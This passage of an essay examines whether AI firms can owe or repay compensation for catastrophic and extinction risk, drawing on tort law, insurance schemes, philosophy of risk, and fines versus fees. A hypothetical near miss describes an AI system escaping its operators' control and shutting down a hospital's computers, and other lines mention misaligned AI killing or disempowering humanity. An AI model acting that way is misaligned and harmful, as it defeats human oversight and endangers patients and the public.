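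If each firm can excuse itself by pointing to what the others would have done, no firm owes anything for a danger they all created together. Courts have faced a similar problem when two people separately start fires and either fire alone would have burned down the same house. They generally hold both people liable, although each can truthfully say that the house would have burned anyway.

The steamship in Duluth suggests another reply. Suppose that if the Reynolds had not been at the dock, a heavier ship would have taken its place and done $1,000 of damage instead of $500. The dock's owners would be better off because the Reynolds was there, but the shipping company would still have saved its ship at their expense, and it seems reasonable for them to bill it for $500. The greater damage they avoided is a reason for them to be glad that the Reynolds was there, but not a reason for them to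 pay for the damage it did.

If the racing argument is sound, then, a firm may build but still owes a debt for the risk from its own systems, which is 2 points in the example rather than 7 points or nothing. This rule would be harsh on a firm that, like the sober passenger at the wheel, made everyone safer and earned nothing from it, but less harsh on one that hopes to make trillions of dollars. Such a firm also has an interest in exaggerating how reckless its rivals would have been without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened if it had stayed out.

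Charging each firm only for its own systems still leaves out any risk it creates by making rivals hurry. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in a post for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, writes that it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first laboratory liable for harm from the race that follows. If the third row of the table is the accurate one, a firm could avoid paying for its largest contribution to the danger.

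### Debtors who cannot pay

The threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful enough only if they could lose as much as they destroy. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. The economist Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s that such a firm will take too little care and has less reason to buy insurance, because bankruptcy already protects it from part of the loss.

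Suppose a firm is worth $1 trillion and its systems carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Spending $100 billion on safety would halve that chance and cut the public's expected loss by $41 trillion. But the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so the spending would reduce its own expected loss only from $10 billion to $5 billion. If it considers only its liability, it won't spend the money.

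The problem arises well short of extinction. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?*, which argues for treating frontier AI like blasting with dynamite, describes a hypothetical system that kills a million people. At $1 million a life, the debt is $1 trillion, which a company as valuable as Anthropic might just be able to pay if its shares kept their value after the disaster. At the American figure of $14.1 million a life, the debt is $14.1 trillion, which the company could not pay. Once a company expects bankruptcy, it has no financial reason to care whether the death toll doubles, though its executives have reasons outside the law to care, including their own survival.

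The pledges do not solve this problem, because the OpenAI Foundation's assets and Anthropic's fund consist mainly of the companies' own shares, which would lose much of their value in a disaster that made people need the money.

### Charging for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting some of the debt earlier. Most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that compensation would be impossible. He would therefore have courts award punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) when an AI system causes a smaller harm related to the larger danger. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the goal is for AI companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

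Suppose deploying a model has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing everyone and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a near miss, in which it might escape its operators' control and shut down a hospital's computers. If each life is valued at $1 million, the expected loss from catastrophe is $82 million. To make the firm's expected payment match that, a court would have to add $820 million to the hospital's compensation after a near miss. A large company could pay that. But if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the same calculation would give $8.2 trillion, and the firm would be judgment-proof again. The remedy works best when catastrophes are very unlikely or near misses are common.

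Weil also concedes, in a post for LawAI, that liability has trouble with dangers that give no warning. In a reply in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he grants that companies might learn to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent catastrophe. Damages should therefore depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Courts would struggle to estimate this, and the two sides' experts would probably disagree by a factor of a thousand.

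In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil's proposal is more likely to make companies bear the cost of the risk. But it would not repay most of the people exposed to that risk, because punitive damages normally go to whoever sued. In the example, the hospital would receive $820 million for a danger it shared with everyone else on Earth.

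### Caps, insurance and no-fault funds

Nuclear power is another industry whose accidents could bankrupt it. American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s, partly because no insurer would cover the worst accidents. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 solved this by requiring operators to buy private insurance, which covered up to about $60 million, and having the federal government guarantee further compensation. The Act originally limited total liability to $560 million. The limit is now roughly $16 billion, most of which reactor operators would contribute jointly after an accident.

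At $1 million a life, $16 billion would compensate for 16,000 deaths. Above the limit, victims must depend on Congress for help. The Act gives people near a reactor a reliable source of compensation for most accidents, but it also shifts part of the worst risks from the industry to the public. Copying the Act for AI would give companies protection that they have not earned by repaying anyone. Tran worries that state backing would leave profits private while the public bore the losses, and notes that AI's products are less clearly a public good than vaccines or renewable energy. He finds more support for state backing where governments take part in the risky activity or profit from it. If Washington accepted 5 per cent of OpenAI, it would have a harder time refusing to help the victims.

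Proposals for AI borrow from the nuclear model to different degrees. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) supports strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Victims would not need to prove fault, and only the developer would pay, up to a maximum sum. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers ways to raise more money to pay claims. Frontier companies could jointly own an insurer and cover one another's disasters. Insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if the disaster occurs. If a company went bankrupt, the rest of the industry could pay the remaining claims.

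Besides raising money, that last arrangement might give companies a reason to demand that their rivals slow down, since they would have to pay for their rivals' disasters. It would also give them a motive to exaggerate their rivals' faults. The proposals conflict over punitive damages. Some scholars want to limit or prohibit them because they make liability harder to insure, whereas Weil needs them to make companies pay for risks that no insurer will cover.

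No-fault funds would help people with smaller injuries. During the pandemic, Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up schemes that compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof that the manufacturer was at fault. Tran thinks this approach suits AI, whose harms are difficult to trace to a particular decision. It would also serve a patient in a country with weak courts better than a lawsuit in California. But a vaccine fund can pay its claims because serious injuries are rare and everyone else is still well enough to contribute.

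Caps, insurance and no-fault funds all deal with payments to people after an injury. A company that had to insure itself would pay before any injury, and a well-calculated premium would come closer to a price for the risk than any pledge does. But the premium would go to the insurer, and if no disaster happened, the people who had borne the risk would receive nothing.

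## Whom to pay if no one survives

If AI killed everyone, the companies responsible could not pay their debt even if they had unlimited money. The argument for this is short.

1. Compensation needs a recipient, who is either the person who suffered the loss or somebody entitled to receive the money in her place.
2. Extinction leaves no recipient.
3. So nobody can compensate anyone for extinction after it has happened.

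Debts usually survive the people they are owed to. If the cabin's owner dies before the hiker comes back with her money, she owes it to his heirs. Human extinction would leave no heirs to pay and no courts to enforce payment. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* points out that nobody could sue after misaligned AI had killed or enslaved humanity. Even if the debt still existed, nobody could repay it.

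The conclusion applies only to payment after the fact. A company could still pay people before the outcome is known, and if it wants to repay them for a risk of extinction, it has to pay them then or at least make a binding promise.

Pledges based on profits are badly suited to compensating people for extinction risk, because they pay out only if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Suppose a company promises everyone $1,000 if its AI succeeds, and it will succeed unless AI kills everyone first. If the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, the promise is worth $990 per person on average. If the chance is 20 per cent, it is worth $800. The promise loses value as the risk grows, whereas compensation for bearing the risk should increase. Shares that a charity can sell now avoid this problem, but only if the charity sells them before a catastrophe.

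### When killing was cheaper than injuring

English law once had a similar gap. In *Baker v Bolton* (1808), an accident threw a man and his wife off the roof of a coach, and she later died. He sued for the loss of her "comfort, fellowship, and assistance". The judge, Lord Ellenborough, let the jury compensate the husband for his bruises, and for his distress and the loss of her company until she died, but for nothing after that. In a civil court, the judge said, "the death of a human being could not be complained of as an injury". The wife's own right to sue also ended when she died.

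A coach owner who crippled a passenger might therefore owe him a large sum, but one who killed him instantly might owe nothing. This became a scandal as railways spread. Juries responded by reviving the deodand, an old rule under which the owner of an object that caused a death had to forfeit it or pay its value. After a railway accident at Sonning Cutting in 1841, a jury initially set the payment at £1,000. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and passed the Fatal Accidents Act, which allowed the victim's spouse, parents and children to receive damages. The courts soon limited damages to financial losses, and English families could not claim for grief until the 1980s. Most American states passed statutes modelled on the Act, according to *From Loss of Services to Loss of Support* (2018), although they treated the deaths of husbands and wives differently.

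The Act directed compensation to the victim's family, so it does not help when the victim leaves none. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) discusses attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, for fear that it would create a black hole. It notes that in America, someone who instantly kills a person with no family or loved ones still usually owes nothing for the death. Taken literally, this would mean that someone who quickly destroyed the whole planet would owe nothing, as the article points out.

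Extinction would also kill the families who could sue, so AI companies would be in the same position as defendants under the 1808 rule that barred civil claims for a death. If a model crippled a million people, their lawsuits could bankrupt its maker, but if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. A company that considered only its potential liability would therefore assign no cost to the worst possible outcome.

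When money would come too late, a court can sometimes order people to stop. Under one American test, a judge may temporarily halt an activity if the case raises serious questions and the claimant stands to lose far more than the defendant. In the collider case, losing the Earth was obviously worse than delaying physics research. It was harder to decide whether the questions were serious, because judges could not check the calculations and most of the expert witnesses feared losing either their jobs or their lives. No court had ruled on the substance by 2009. A judge deciding whether to halt the training of an AI model would face much the same problem.

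### Whether a risk is a loss

A company could pay everyone now, while there are still people to pay. But most people at risk from AI have not yet suffered an identifiable loss, so it is unclear what the payment would be for.

Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, points it at his sleeping housemate and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, she never finds out, and he never does it again. Almost everyone agrees that he did something seriously wrong, but philosophers disagree about whether he also harmed her, in the sense of leaving her worse off.

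The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that exposure to risk can be a harm in itself, because people want not to be at risk and the man has frustrated that desire. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a version of this view while admitting that it is widely unpopular. The usual objection is that people want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid what it might lead to. A traveller wants a taxi to come so he can catch his train. If the train is cancelled, he gains nothing from the taxi arriving on time. Likewise, if the gun doesn't fire, the housemate has what she really wanted, which was not to be shot.

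John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, holds that risk reduces a person's autonomy. If someone hides traps in a field, a walker has fewer safe paths across it, even if she never steps on a trap or learns that they are there. A review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, objects that this doesn't explain how risk limits anyone, except metaphorically. His account fits extinction especially badly, because the danger is the same whichever path a person takes. A girl in Azerbaijan, for example, can still choose between becoming a doctor and becoming a farmer.

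*When the Risk of Harm Harms* argues that deliberately exposing people to a risk without their agreement can wrong and harm them, because it can deny their moral status and so damage their interest in dignity. This is a natural complaint against companies that describe the danger in their own documents. But on this account, imposing such a risk is wrong when the balance of reasons is against anyone imposing it. If the racing argument is sound, the balance of reasons favours the company, and it is no longer clear that the company has denied anyone's moral status.

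The legal philosopher Stephen Perry concludes in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights* that risk is not a harm in itself. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (2022) argues that a risk cannot by itself interfere with anyone's interests, though imposing it may still be wrong. A probability often measures only what people don't know. *The Black Hole Case* gives the example of a peach with a one in a billion chance of carrying a lethal germ. The peach either carries the germ or it doesn't. Similarly, it may turn out that a particular AI system could never have killed anyone, and then it is hard to say what people lost by living alongside it.

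The view that risk is itself a harm also faces a difficulty when the risked harm happens. Suppose a factory exposes Ann to a 50 per cent chance of going blind and Ben to a 25 per cent chance, and both go blind. If risk were an additional harm, Ann would be worse off than Ben, which seems wrong, since they are equally blind. Finkelstein answers that the blindness absorbs the harm of the risk. This implies that going blind made less difference to Ann than to Ben, because she had already suffered more of the harm, and that is no easier to believe.

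The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument, but risk can still cause losses. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, separates the claim that a risk is itself a harm from the claim that it has harmful consequences. A woman who cannot sleep because she is afraid of AI has lost something, and a company could pay her for it. But if companies paid only for fear, people who had never heard of the danger would get nothing, and a company that warned the public honestly would owe more than one that kept quiet.

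Courts have generally sided with the sceptics. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023; a different Perry) cite many statements that people can sue for an accident only if it has harmed them. American courts are divided about people who sue over a risk that has not yet injured them, such as owners of a defective product that has not yet caused an accident. In *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, Scheuerman thinks that such people should not be compensated. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that if liability requires harm, merely raising a statistical chance of death should not make anyone liable.

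Waiting to see who is hurt works well enough for car accidents, because the victims or their families can collect. With extinction, the company would never pay, since either nobody has died and it owes nothing for the risk, or nobody is left to collect. This is a good reason to make companies pay in advance, even if risk is not a harm. Advance payment also has theoretical support in the philosopher David McCarthy's suggestion that people should be liable for imposing a risk of harm on others, which Handfield and Pisciotta defend in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*

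The money would then resemble the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs, except that workers agree to take those jobs. It would not be compensation in the strict sense, because it would not restore anything people had lost.

### Paying the people who come through

A company could instead wait until the danger has passed and then pay everyone who survived. A woman can't spend money after AI has killed her, so she loses little by being paid only if she survives. Suppose the company owes her $10,000 for bearing a 1 per cent risk of death. It could promise her $10,101 if she survives, which is worth $10,000 on average. For a 10 per cent risk, a debt of $100,000 would become a promise of $111,111.

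This works only if she has an enforceable claim and the promised sum rises with the risk. No existing pledge meets either condition. The company would also have to decide when the danger had passed, which is difficult while it keeps releasing more powerful models.

A generous payment might share a company's gains without compensating people for the risk they bore. Suppose a company gives $10,000 to everyone alive on 1 January 2040. If a man bore the risk for years but died of a heart attack in December 2039, his family gets nothing on his behalf. A baby born that same month gets the full amount after bearing the risk for a few weeks. If the company were paying for the risk, it would pay according to how long each person had been exposed, and it would pay the man's heirs.

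Weil's plan to charge companies extra after a near miss would also pay the wrong people, if its purpose were repayment. In his example, an AI system harms 100 people in a clinical trial, and each receives an extra $20 million for a catastrophe the system might have caused. If that catastrophe would have threatened everyone on Earth, splitting the $2 billion equally would give each person about 24 cents.

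### Repaying people by making them safer

A company could also compensate people by lowering the risk. Research that makes a catastrophe less likely helps everyone, including people who have no bank account and have never heard of AI. The OpenAI Foundation's spending on AI resilience and Anthropic employees' gifts to safety groups might count as such compensation.

Safety research could also be worth much more to people than cash. A $1 billion dividend would give each person about 12 cents. At $1 million per life, spending the same money on research would be worth more to them if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 8 million. Nobody could measure a reduction that small, but a good research programme could plausibly achieve a far larger one.

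Safety work repays people only if it lowers a risk that the company was not already obliged to lower, such as the risk from its rivals' models. Making its own models safer does not count, because the company already has a duty to do that.

In the earlier invented example, the careful firm's systems account for 2 percentage points of the 7 per cent risk, and its rivals' systems account for 5. If the firm's foundation paid for safety tools that its rivals adopted, and these cut the rivals' share by 2 points, everyone would be as safe as if the firm's systems were harmless. This kind of offsetting suits extinction unusually well because extinction would kill everyone, so any reduction in its probability benefits the same people who bore the risk. By contrast, if a factory pollutes one river and cleans up another, the people who live on the first river are still worse off.

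However, the firm can't count its reduction of its rivals' share from 10 points to 5 as repayment, because it already used that reduction to justify building. Repayment has to come on top of whatever made the act permissible, just as the hiker still owes the cabin's owner for the window after surviving the storm.

A technique that stops a model from misbehaving also makes it easier to sell, so a grant for safety research may partly be an investment. Some of this research could also help developers build dangerous systems faster. The cabin's owner can check that his chairs were replaced, but nobody can say how much a particular grant reduced the chance of extinction, and a company that graded its own grants would be tempted to overrate them. Still, funding safety research is probably the best way to repay people for a risk of extinction, because it also helps in the futures where a cheque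 would have been useless.

### The dead and the never-born

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that death does not harm the person who dies, because she no longer exists to suffer anything. The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied that death can be bad for her because it deprives her of the life she would otherwise have had. If Nagel is right, extinction would harm each person who died, and a company that caused it could have wronged them. The living sometimes honour obligations to the dead, for example by carrying out their wills, but after extinction no one would be left to do this.

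People born into a world that AI has already damaged can be owed something, and a fund could set money aside for them now. But a company could not compensate future people for extinction. If humanity survives, extinction hasn't harmed them, and if humanity dies out before they are born, they never exist, so no particular person has been deprived of anything.

Many philosophers still think that the loss of all future generations would be among the worst things about extinction. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the American judge Richard Posner put a price on extinction by valuing everyone then alive at $300 trillion and doubling the figure to allow for future lives, which he called a "crude adjustment". The article then assumes that 6 billion people will be alive in every year until the Sun destroys the Earth, about 5 billion years from now, and that each year of life is worth $129,000,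 for a total of $3.87 septillion.

A government may be able to use such figures to decide how hard it should try to prevent extinction, but it can't use them to work out what anyone is owed. A woman alive today can complain that she may never have the grandchildren she hopes for, because that loss would be her own, but she can't claim compensation on their behalf for the value of their lives. All a company can do for people who might never be born is make their birth more likely.

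### Catastrophes that leave survivors

If AI killed 100 million people, there would still be heirs to pay, and probably courts to make the company pay them. The problem would be finding enough money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats it as obvious that no commercial insurer can cover extinction, and examines whether AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, which insurers could mostly cover. At $1 million a life, that is enough for 20,000 deaths. It also predicts that measures against insurable disasters would make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

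*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) applies the nuclear industry's system of compulsory insurance and capped liability to AI, with the cap set well above what a developer could pay alone. Holding only the developer liable, up to a limit, is meant to keep premiums affordable. Weil objects that regulators know how to make nuclear reactors safe, but nobody knows how to do this for highly capable AI. He says the nuclear model makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. It could therefore still be a reasonable way to pay survivors.

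Paying families also becomes less effective as the death toll rises, because more victims leave no surviving relatives. Suppose everyone belongs to a family of four and each person has the same chance of dying, independent of the others. The table shows how many deaths would leave a relative who could claim.

| Share of people killed | Deaths per 100 people | Deaths with a surviving relative |
|---|---|---|
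| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 44 |
| 90% | 90 | 24 |
| 99% | 99 | 3 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

In this example, the number of claims peaks when about 63 per cent of people die, and falls after that. A company would owe families less for killing 90 per cent of humanity than for killing half of it. Real families are larger and more spread out, so the peak would come at a higher death toll, but the courts would probably have stopped working long before then. If AI permanently disempowered humanity without killing anyone, billions of people would have a claim but no court that could enforce it.

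## Fines, fees and buying permission

If AI companies paid people for bearing the risk of a catastrophe, the payment could be a penalty for imposing a risk the companies should not have imposed, or the price of imposing it. Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) draws the same distinction in law, where the penalty is called a sanction. People who face a price can decide how much of an activity is worth paying for, but they are not supposed to make that calculation about a forbidden act. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?* gives the example of parking and drunk driving. Many people treat a parking fine as the cost of a convenient space, but few think a drunk driver can buy the right to drive home by paying a fine.

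The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2013) distinguishes fines from fees by whether they express disapproval. A government that fines people for littering is condemning litter, whereas a fee is a price and implies no moral judgment. *What Money Can't (shouldn't) Buy* (2018), a set of notes on Sandel's 2012 book about the limits of markets, includes two of his examples. In 2003 Finland, which sets speeding fines according to income, fined the heir to a sausage business €170,000 for driving at 80 kilometres per hour in a 40 zone. In 2010 a candidate for governor of Nevada proposed letting drivers pay $25 a day to travel at 90 miles per hour on certain roads. The $25 would have been a fee, because drivers who paid it would have been allowed to go that fast.

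People sometimes treat a fine as if it were a fee. A contractor who can walk without difficulty might park in a disabled space every day and count the fines as a business expense. Fare dodgers on the Paris Metro set up a fund that covers their fines for about $8.50 a month, when a monthly pass costs $74. Even if the contractor pays every fine, disabled drivers still have a complaint, because they needed the space and the city did not intend to sell it.

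### The day-care study

The best-known evidence that a fine can turn into a fee is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine is a Price* (2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay if a parent was late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late parents. They then introduced a fine in six randomly chosen centres and removed it without explanation at the start of week 17.

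The fine was 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parent came more than ten minutes late. The managers announced it on the noticeboard and added it to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. The money went to the centre's owner, not to the teacher who had waited. Parents rarely came after half past four, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was about the price of half an hour of babysitting.

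The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the study's data.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled in the centres with the fine, and it stayed high when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data do not show which is right. The first is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late. The contract did not mention lateness, so parents might have feared that the centre would expel a child who was often collected late. The small fine let them infer that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed this after it ended. The second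 is that parents stopped seeing the teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse, and began to see her time as something they could buy.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the result. In a passage quoted on Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks, recorded each family separately, and arranged for Rubinstein to call the managers. Lateness again rose under the fine, and it rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who were often late before the fine. The second study answers much of the criticism, but the same two researchers ran both.

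Other tests have given mixed results. In online surveys, people who imagined themselves as parents at a day-care centre said that a fine would make them late less often, and they returned to their original answers when the fine ended. People may not predict their own behaviour on a busy afternoon very well, but the surveys count against a general rule that fines make the fined behaviour more common. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have worked.

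*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) is the most useful follow-up for thinking about repayment. The experimenters paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants had to pay the partner a fine if they broke the agreement. On average the fine didn't change how likely people were to do the task, because it made selfish participants more likely to do it and people who cared about others less likely. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the people who cared about others became more likely to keep their word.

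Kornhauser and colleagues conclude that people who pay the person they have let down can see the payment as a fair exchange, whereas money paid to somebody else can only be a penalty. A payment from AI companies to the people at risk comes closer to repaying a debt than a grant to a charity does, but it might also make a conscientious executive more comfortable about imposing the risk. The experiment involved a little extra work in a laboratory, so it can only suggest this possibility.

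### What an AI pledge resembles

Suppose the owner of a delivery company lets his vans speed through a village that has no speed limit, and promises the village 5 per cent of his profits if the company ever becomes very successful. This isn't a fine, because he has broken no rule and nobody has made him pay. It isn't much of a fee either, because the villagers never agreed to it and he owes the same percentage whether his vans drive at 60 or 90. If faster deliveries make him richer, the village receives more money for putting up with more danger, but if the company fails it receives nothing, even if a van has hit someone.

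The AI pledges are like this promise in the relevant ways. Companies make them before any catastrophe, which is when people normally pay fees, but the amount depends on profits or share prices, and no one has forbidden the activity. A pledge is more like a gift that depends on the giver's success. People may treat it as a fee anyway. The parents in Haifa apparently did this with a payment that the manager had called a fine, so calling a payment a gift may not prevent it.

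### A correct price on risk

Many economists would say that the van owner's promise uses the wrong formula, and that he should pay a price that rises with the danger. The English economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a tax equal to the harm an activity does to other people makes the person responsible take that harm into account. If the activity is still worthwhile after the tax, it should go ahead, and if not, the person will stop without a ban.

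At the earlier value of $1 million a life, such a tax on AI would be $8.2 billion for each one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Suppose a company can either release a model now, with a risk of 5 in a million, and earn $30 billion, or spend six months and $10 billion on tests that reduce the risk to 1 in a million.

| Choice | Profit with no payment | Profit after a 5% pledge | Profit after the tax |
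|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $30 billion | $28.5 billion | −$11 billion |
| Test first | $20 billion | $19 billion | $11.8 billion |

The company will test the model only if it has to pay the tax. The pledge, even at 80 per cent, doesn't change its decision because it takes the same share of the profit from both choices, so the more profitable choice stays more profitable. Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren (2025), in *How the design of cartel fines affects prices*, reach a similar result for companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. In their theoretical model, a fine based on profit doesn't change the price the cartel chooses, a fine based on revenue raises it, and a fine based on how much the cartel overcharges lowers it. In an experiment with 279 participants, prices were highest when fines depended on revenue and lowest when they depended on the overcharge, even though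 the expected fine was the same. The kind of fine didn't affect how often participants formed cartels.

The economist Steven Landsburg applies the same reasoning to traffic. In a passage that Liberty Unbound quotes and rejects, he writes that a driver willing to pay $500 to do 25 miles per hour in a 20 zone "ought to be speeding". He measures the benefit of speeding by what the driver would pay and compares it with the danger to other drivers. He could be right about the total benefits and harms, but the other drivers bear the danger without having agreed to it or received any of the money. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish rules that let someone take a thing only with the holder's consent from rules that let them take it and pay damages. A tax on risk is closer to the second kind.

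Sandel argues that some things should not be for sale even if selling them would be efficient. One reason is that poor people may have no real choice about selling. Another is that a price can change how people see the thing sold. He discusses a proposal to give each country a quota of refugees and let rich countries pay others to take theirs. More refugees might find asylum, but governments would start to see them as burdens to get rid of or as a source of income. Sandel grants that someone could accept this objection and still conclude that the scheme does more good than harm.

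Sandel's worry about attitudes is partly an empirical claim, and researchers have tested it on pollution. In 1997 he objected that pollution permits make pollution "just another cost of doing business". In *Does Paying to Pollute Make Pollution Seem Less Bad?*, a study of more than 2,000 Americans, Kim (2024) told some participants that the government regulated an invented pollutant, malzene, through a market. This did not make them judge the pollution less harshly. Sandel has also softened his view of permits "to some extent", according to a review published by FEE, a free-market foundation, though he still fears that a global market in pollution would discourage shared sacrifice. There is therefore little evidence that a tax on AI risk would make the public think the risk was acceptable, although the people paying the tax might come to think so.

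Cooter offers a better argument against relying on a price. He recommended prices where officials can measure the harm but don't know how people ought to behave, and sanctions in the reverse case. Officials can't reliably measure the harm of a catastrophe, and no price was sufficient for a 10 per cent chance of death in the earlier calculation. A government that sets a pollution tax too low can raise it the following year, but a mistake about extinction might be permanent. The economist's case for prices is good for small risks that somebody can estimate. Above some level of risk, a government would do better to forbid the release, just as it charges for parking but prohibits drunk driving. Choosing that level is also difficult, but it requires less precise knowledge than setting a price for every possible risk.

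### Carbon offsets and indulgences

Carbon offsets are the modern payment most like a price for harmless wrongdoing. A traveller whose flight emits a tonne of carbon dioxide pays somebody else to remove a tonne or avoid emitting one. A tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, so if the offset works, the climate is no worse than if the traveller had stayed at home. John Broome defended offsetting on roughly this ground in *Climate Matters* (2012). On this argument, a person who reliably offsets a flight has harmed no one, and it's hard to see what they would still need to apologise for.

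In practice, many offsets don't work. Sellers have earned credits for protecting forests that nobody was about to cut down. Thales West and colleagues examined forest projects in six countries in a 2023 *Science* paper and found that most had not significantly reduced deforestation. Travellers who bought those credits paid in full, but their emissions were not offset. This failure doesn't refute the economist's argument, since he only recommended paying for reductions that take place.

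Indulgences are a harder case for him. In medieval Catholic teaching, a sinner who repented and confessed was forgiven but might still face punishment on earth or in purgatory. An indulgence reduced that punishment. The Church did not officially teach that money could buy forgiveness, and a thief still had to return what he had stolen. But by 1517 preachers such as Johann Tetzel were offering indulgences in Germany to raise money for St Peter's Basilica in Rome. The suggested payments depended on rank and wealth, much as Finland's speeding fines depend on income. Kings and archbishops were to give 25 gold guilders, and people with no money could pray and fast instead.

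In his Ninety-five Theses, Martin Luther objected that the sale of indulgences taught people to avoid punishment, which a truly sorry person would accept. He argued that they would do better to give to the poor. Protestants later told a story, probably invented, about a nobleman who bought an indulgence for a future sin from the seller Johann Tetzel and then robbed him. In the story, paying in advance works like a licence to sin. In 1567 Pope Pius V cancelled indulgences that required a payment.

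Charging a higher or more accurate price for indulgences would not have met Luther's objections. The money paid for a basilica and did nothing for the people the sinner had wronged, and the sinner's punishment was supposed to be part of his repentance. An offset can work without remorse because it prevents the harm, but even under the Church's own rules, an indulgence was worthless without remorse.

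AI companies' spending includes some of each kind. Paying for safety tools that rivals adopt, as in the earlier example, is something like buying an offset, and it is as hard to verify as the forest projects. A grant for AI literacy or medical research doesn't reduce the risk, however much good it does, so anyone who counted it against the risk would be treating it as an indulgence.

### The EU's fines as a price

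Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start imposing these fines in August 2026.

The maximum fine, three per cent of annual turnover, is about 11 days' revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in less than $120 billion a year, so neither could be fined more than about $3.6 billion. Alphabet takes in more than $350 billion, so its limit would be more than $10 billion. The Finnish speeding fine was a similar share of income, at 2.4 per cent of the driver's €7 million a year. But the driver saved perhaps a few minutes by speeding, whereas an AI company that skips its tests might gain a lead over its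 rivals.

In the example of the tax, testing the model cost $10 billion. A company with $120 billion in revenue that cared only about money would save $6.4 billion by releasing the model untested and paying the maximum fine of $3.6 billion. If it thought it had an even chance of escaping punishment, its expected fine would be $1.8 billion. This leaves out the damage to its reputation and any later fines, which could be larger than the first.

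The fine is meant as a penalty, not a fee. Providers of the most capable models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine a company that deliberately or negligently fails to do so. It can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. In principle, a company can't pay to ignore such a request, but under Article 101 the penalty for ignoring it is another fine with the same limit. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so the fine can reflect the danger, but only up to a limit that depends on the company's turnover.

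The Act also leaves most of the imposed risk unpriced, because a company that carries out every required test and reduces the risk as the rules demand owes nothing for the risk that remains. Speeding fines work the same way, charging drivers for breaking the limit but not for the danger of driving within it. The Act's fines give companies a reason to be careful, which the pledges don't, but they do not repay people for the risk. Fines that the Commission collects normally go into the EU's budget.

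### Whether giving makes wrongdoing easier

A company that has promised a fortune to charity might feel freer to take risks. O'Keefe and colleagues raised this possibility for the windfall clause, and psychologists call the general idea moral licensing. In an early study, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) let some people disagree with sexist statements or choose a woman or a black candidate for a job. Those people were then more willing to favour a man or a white candidate for another job, apparently because they had already shown they were not prejudiced.

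Later studies extended the idea to giving. Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) asked participants to write about themselves using flattering or unflattering words and then invited them to donate to charity. Those who used flattering words gave about $1 on average, and those who used unflattering ones gave about $5. Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong (2010) reported that people who bought environmentally friendly products in an experiment were more likely to cheat and steal afterwards.

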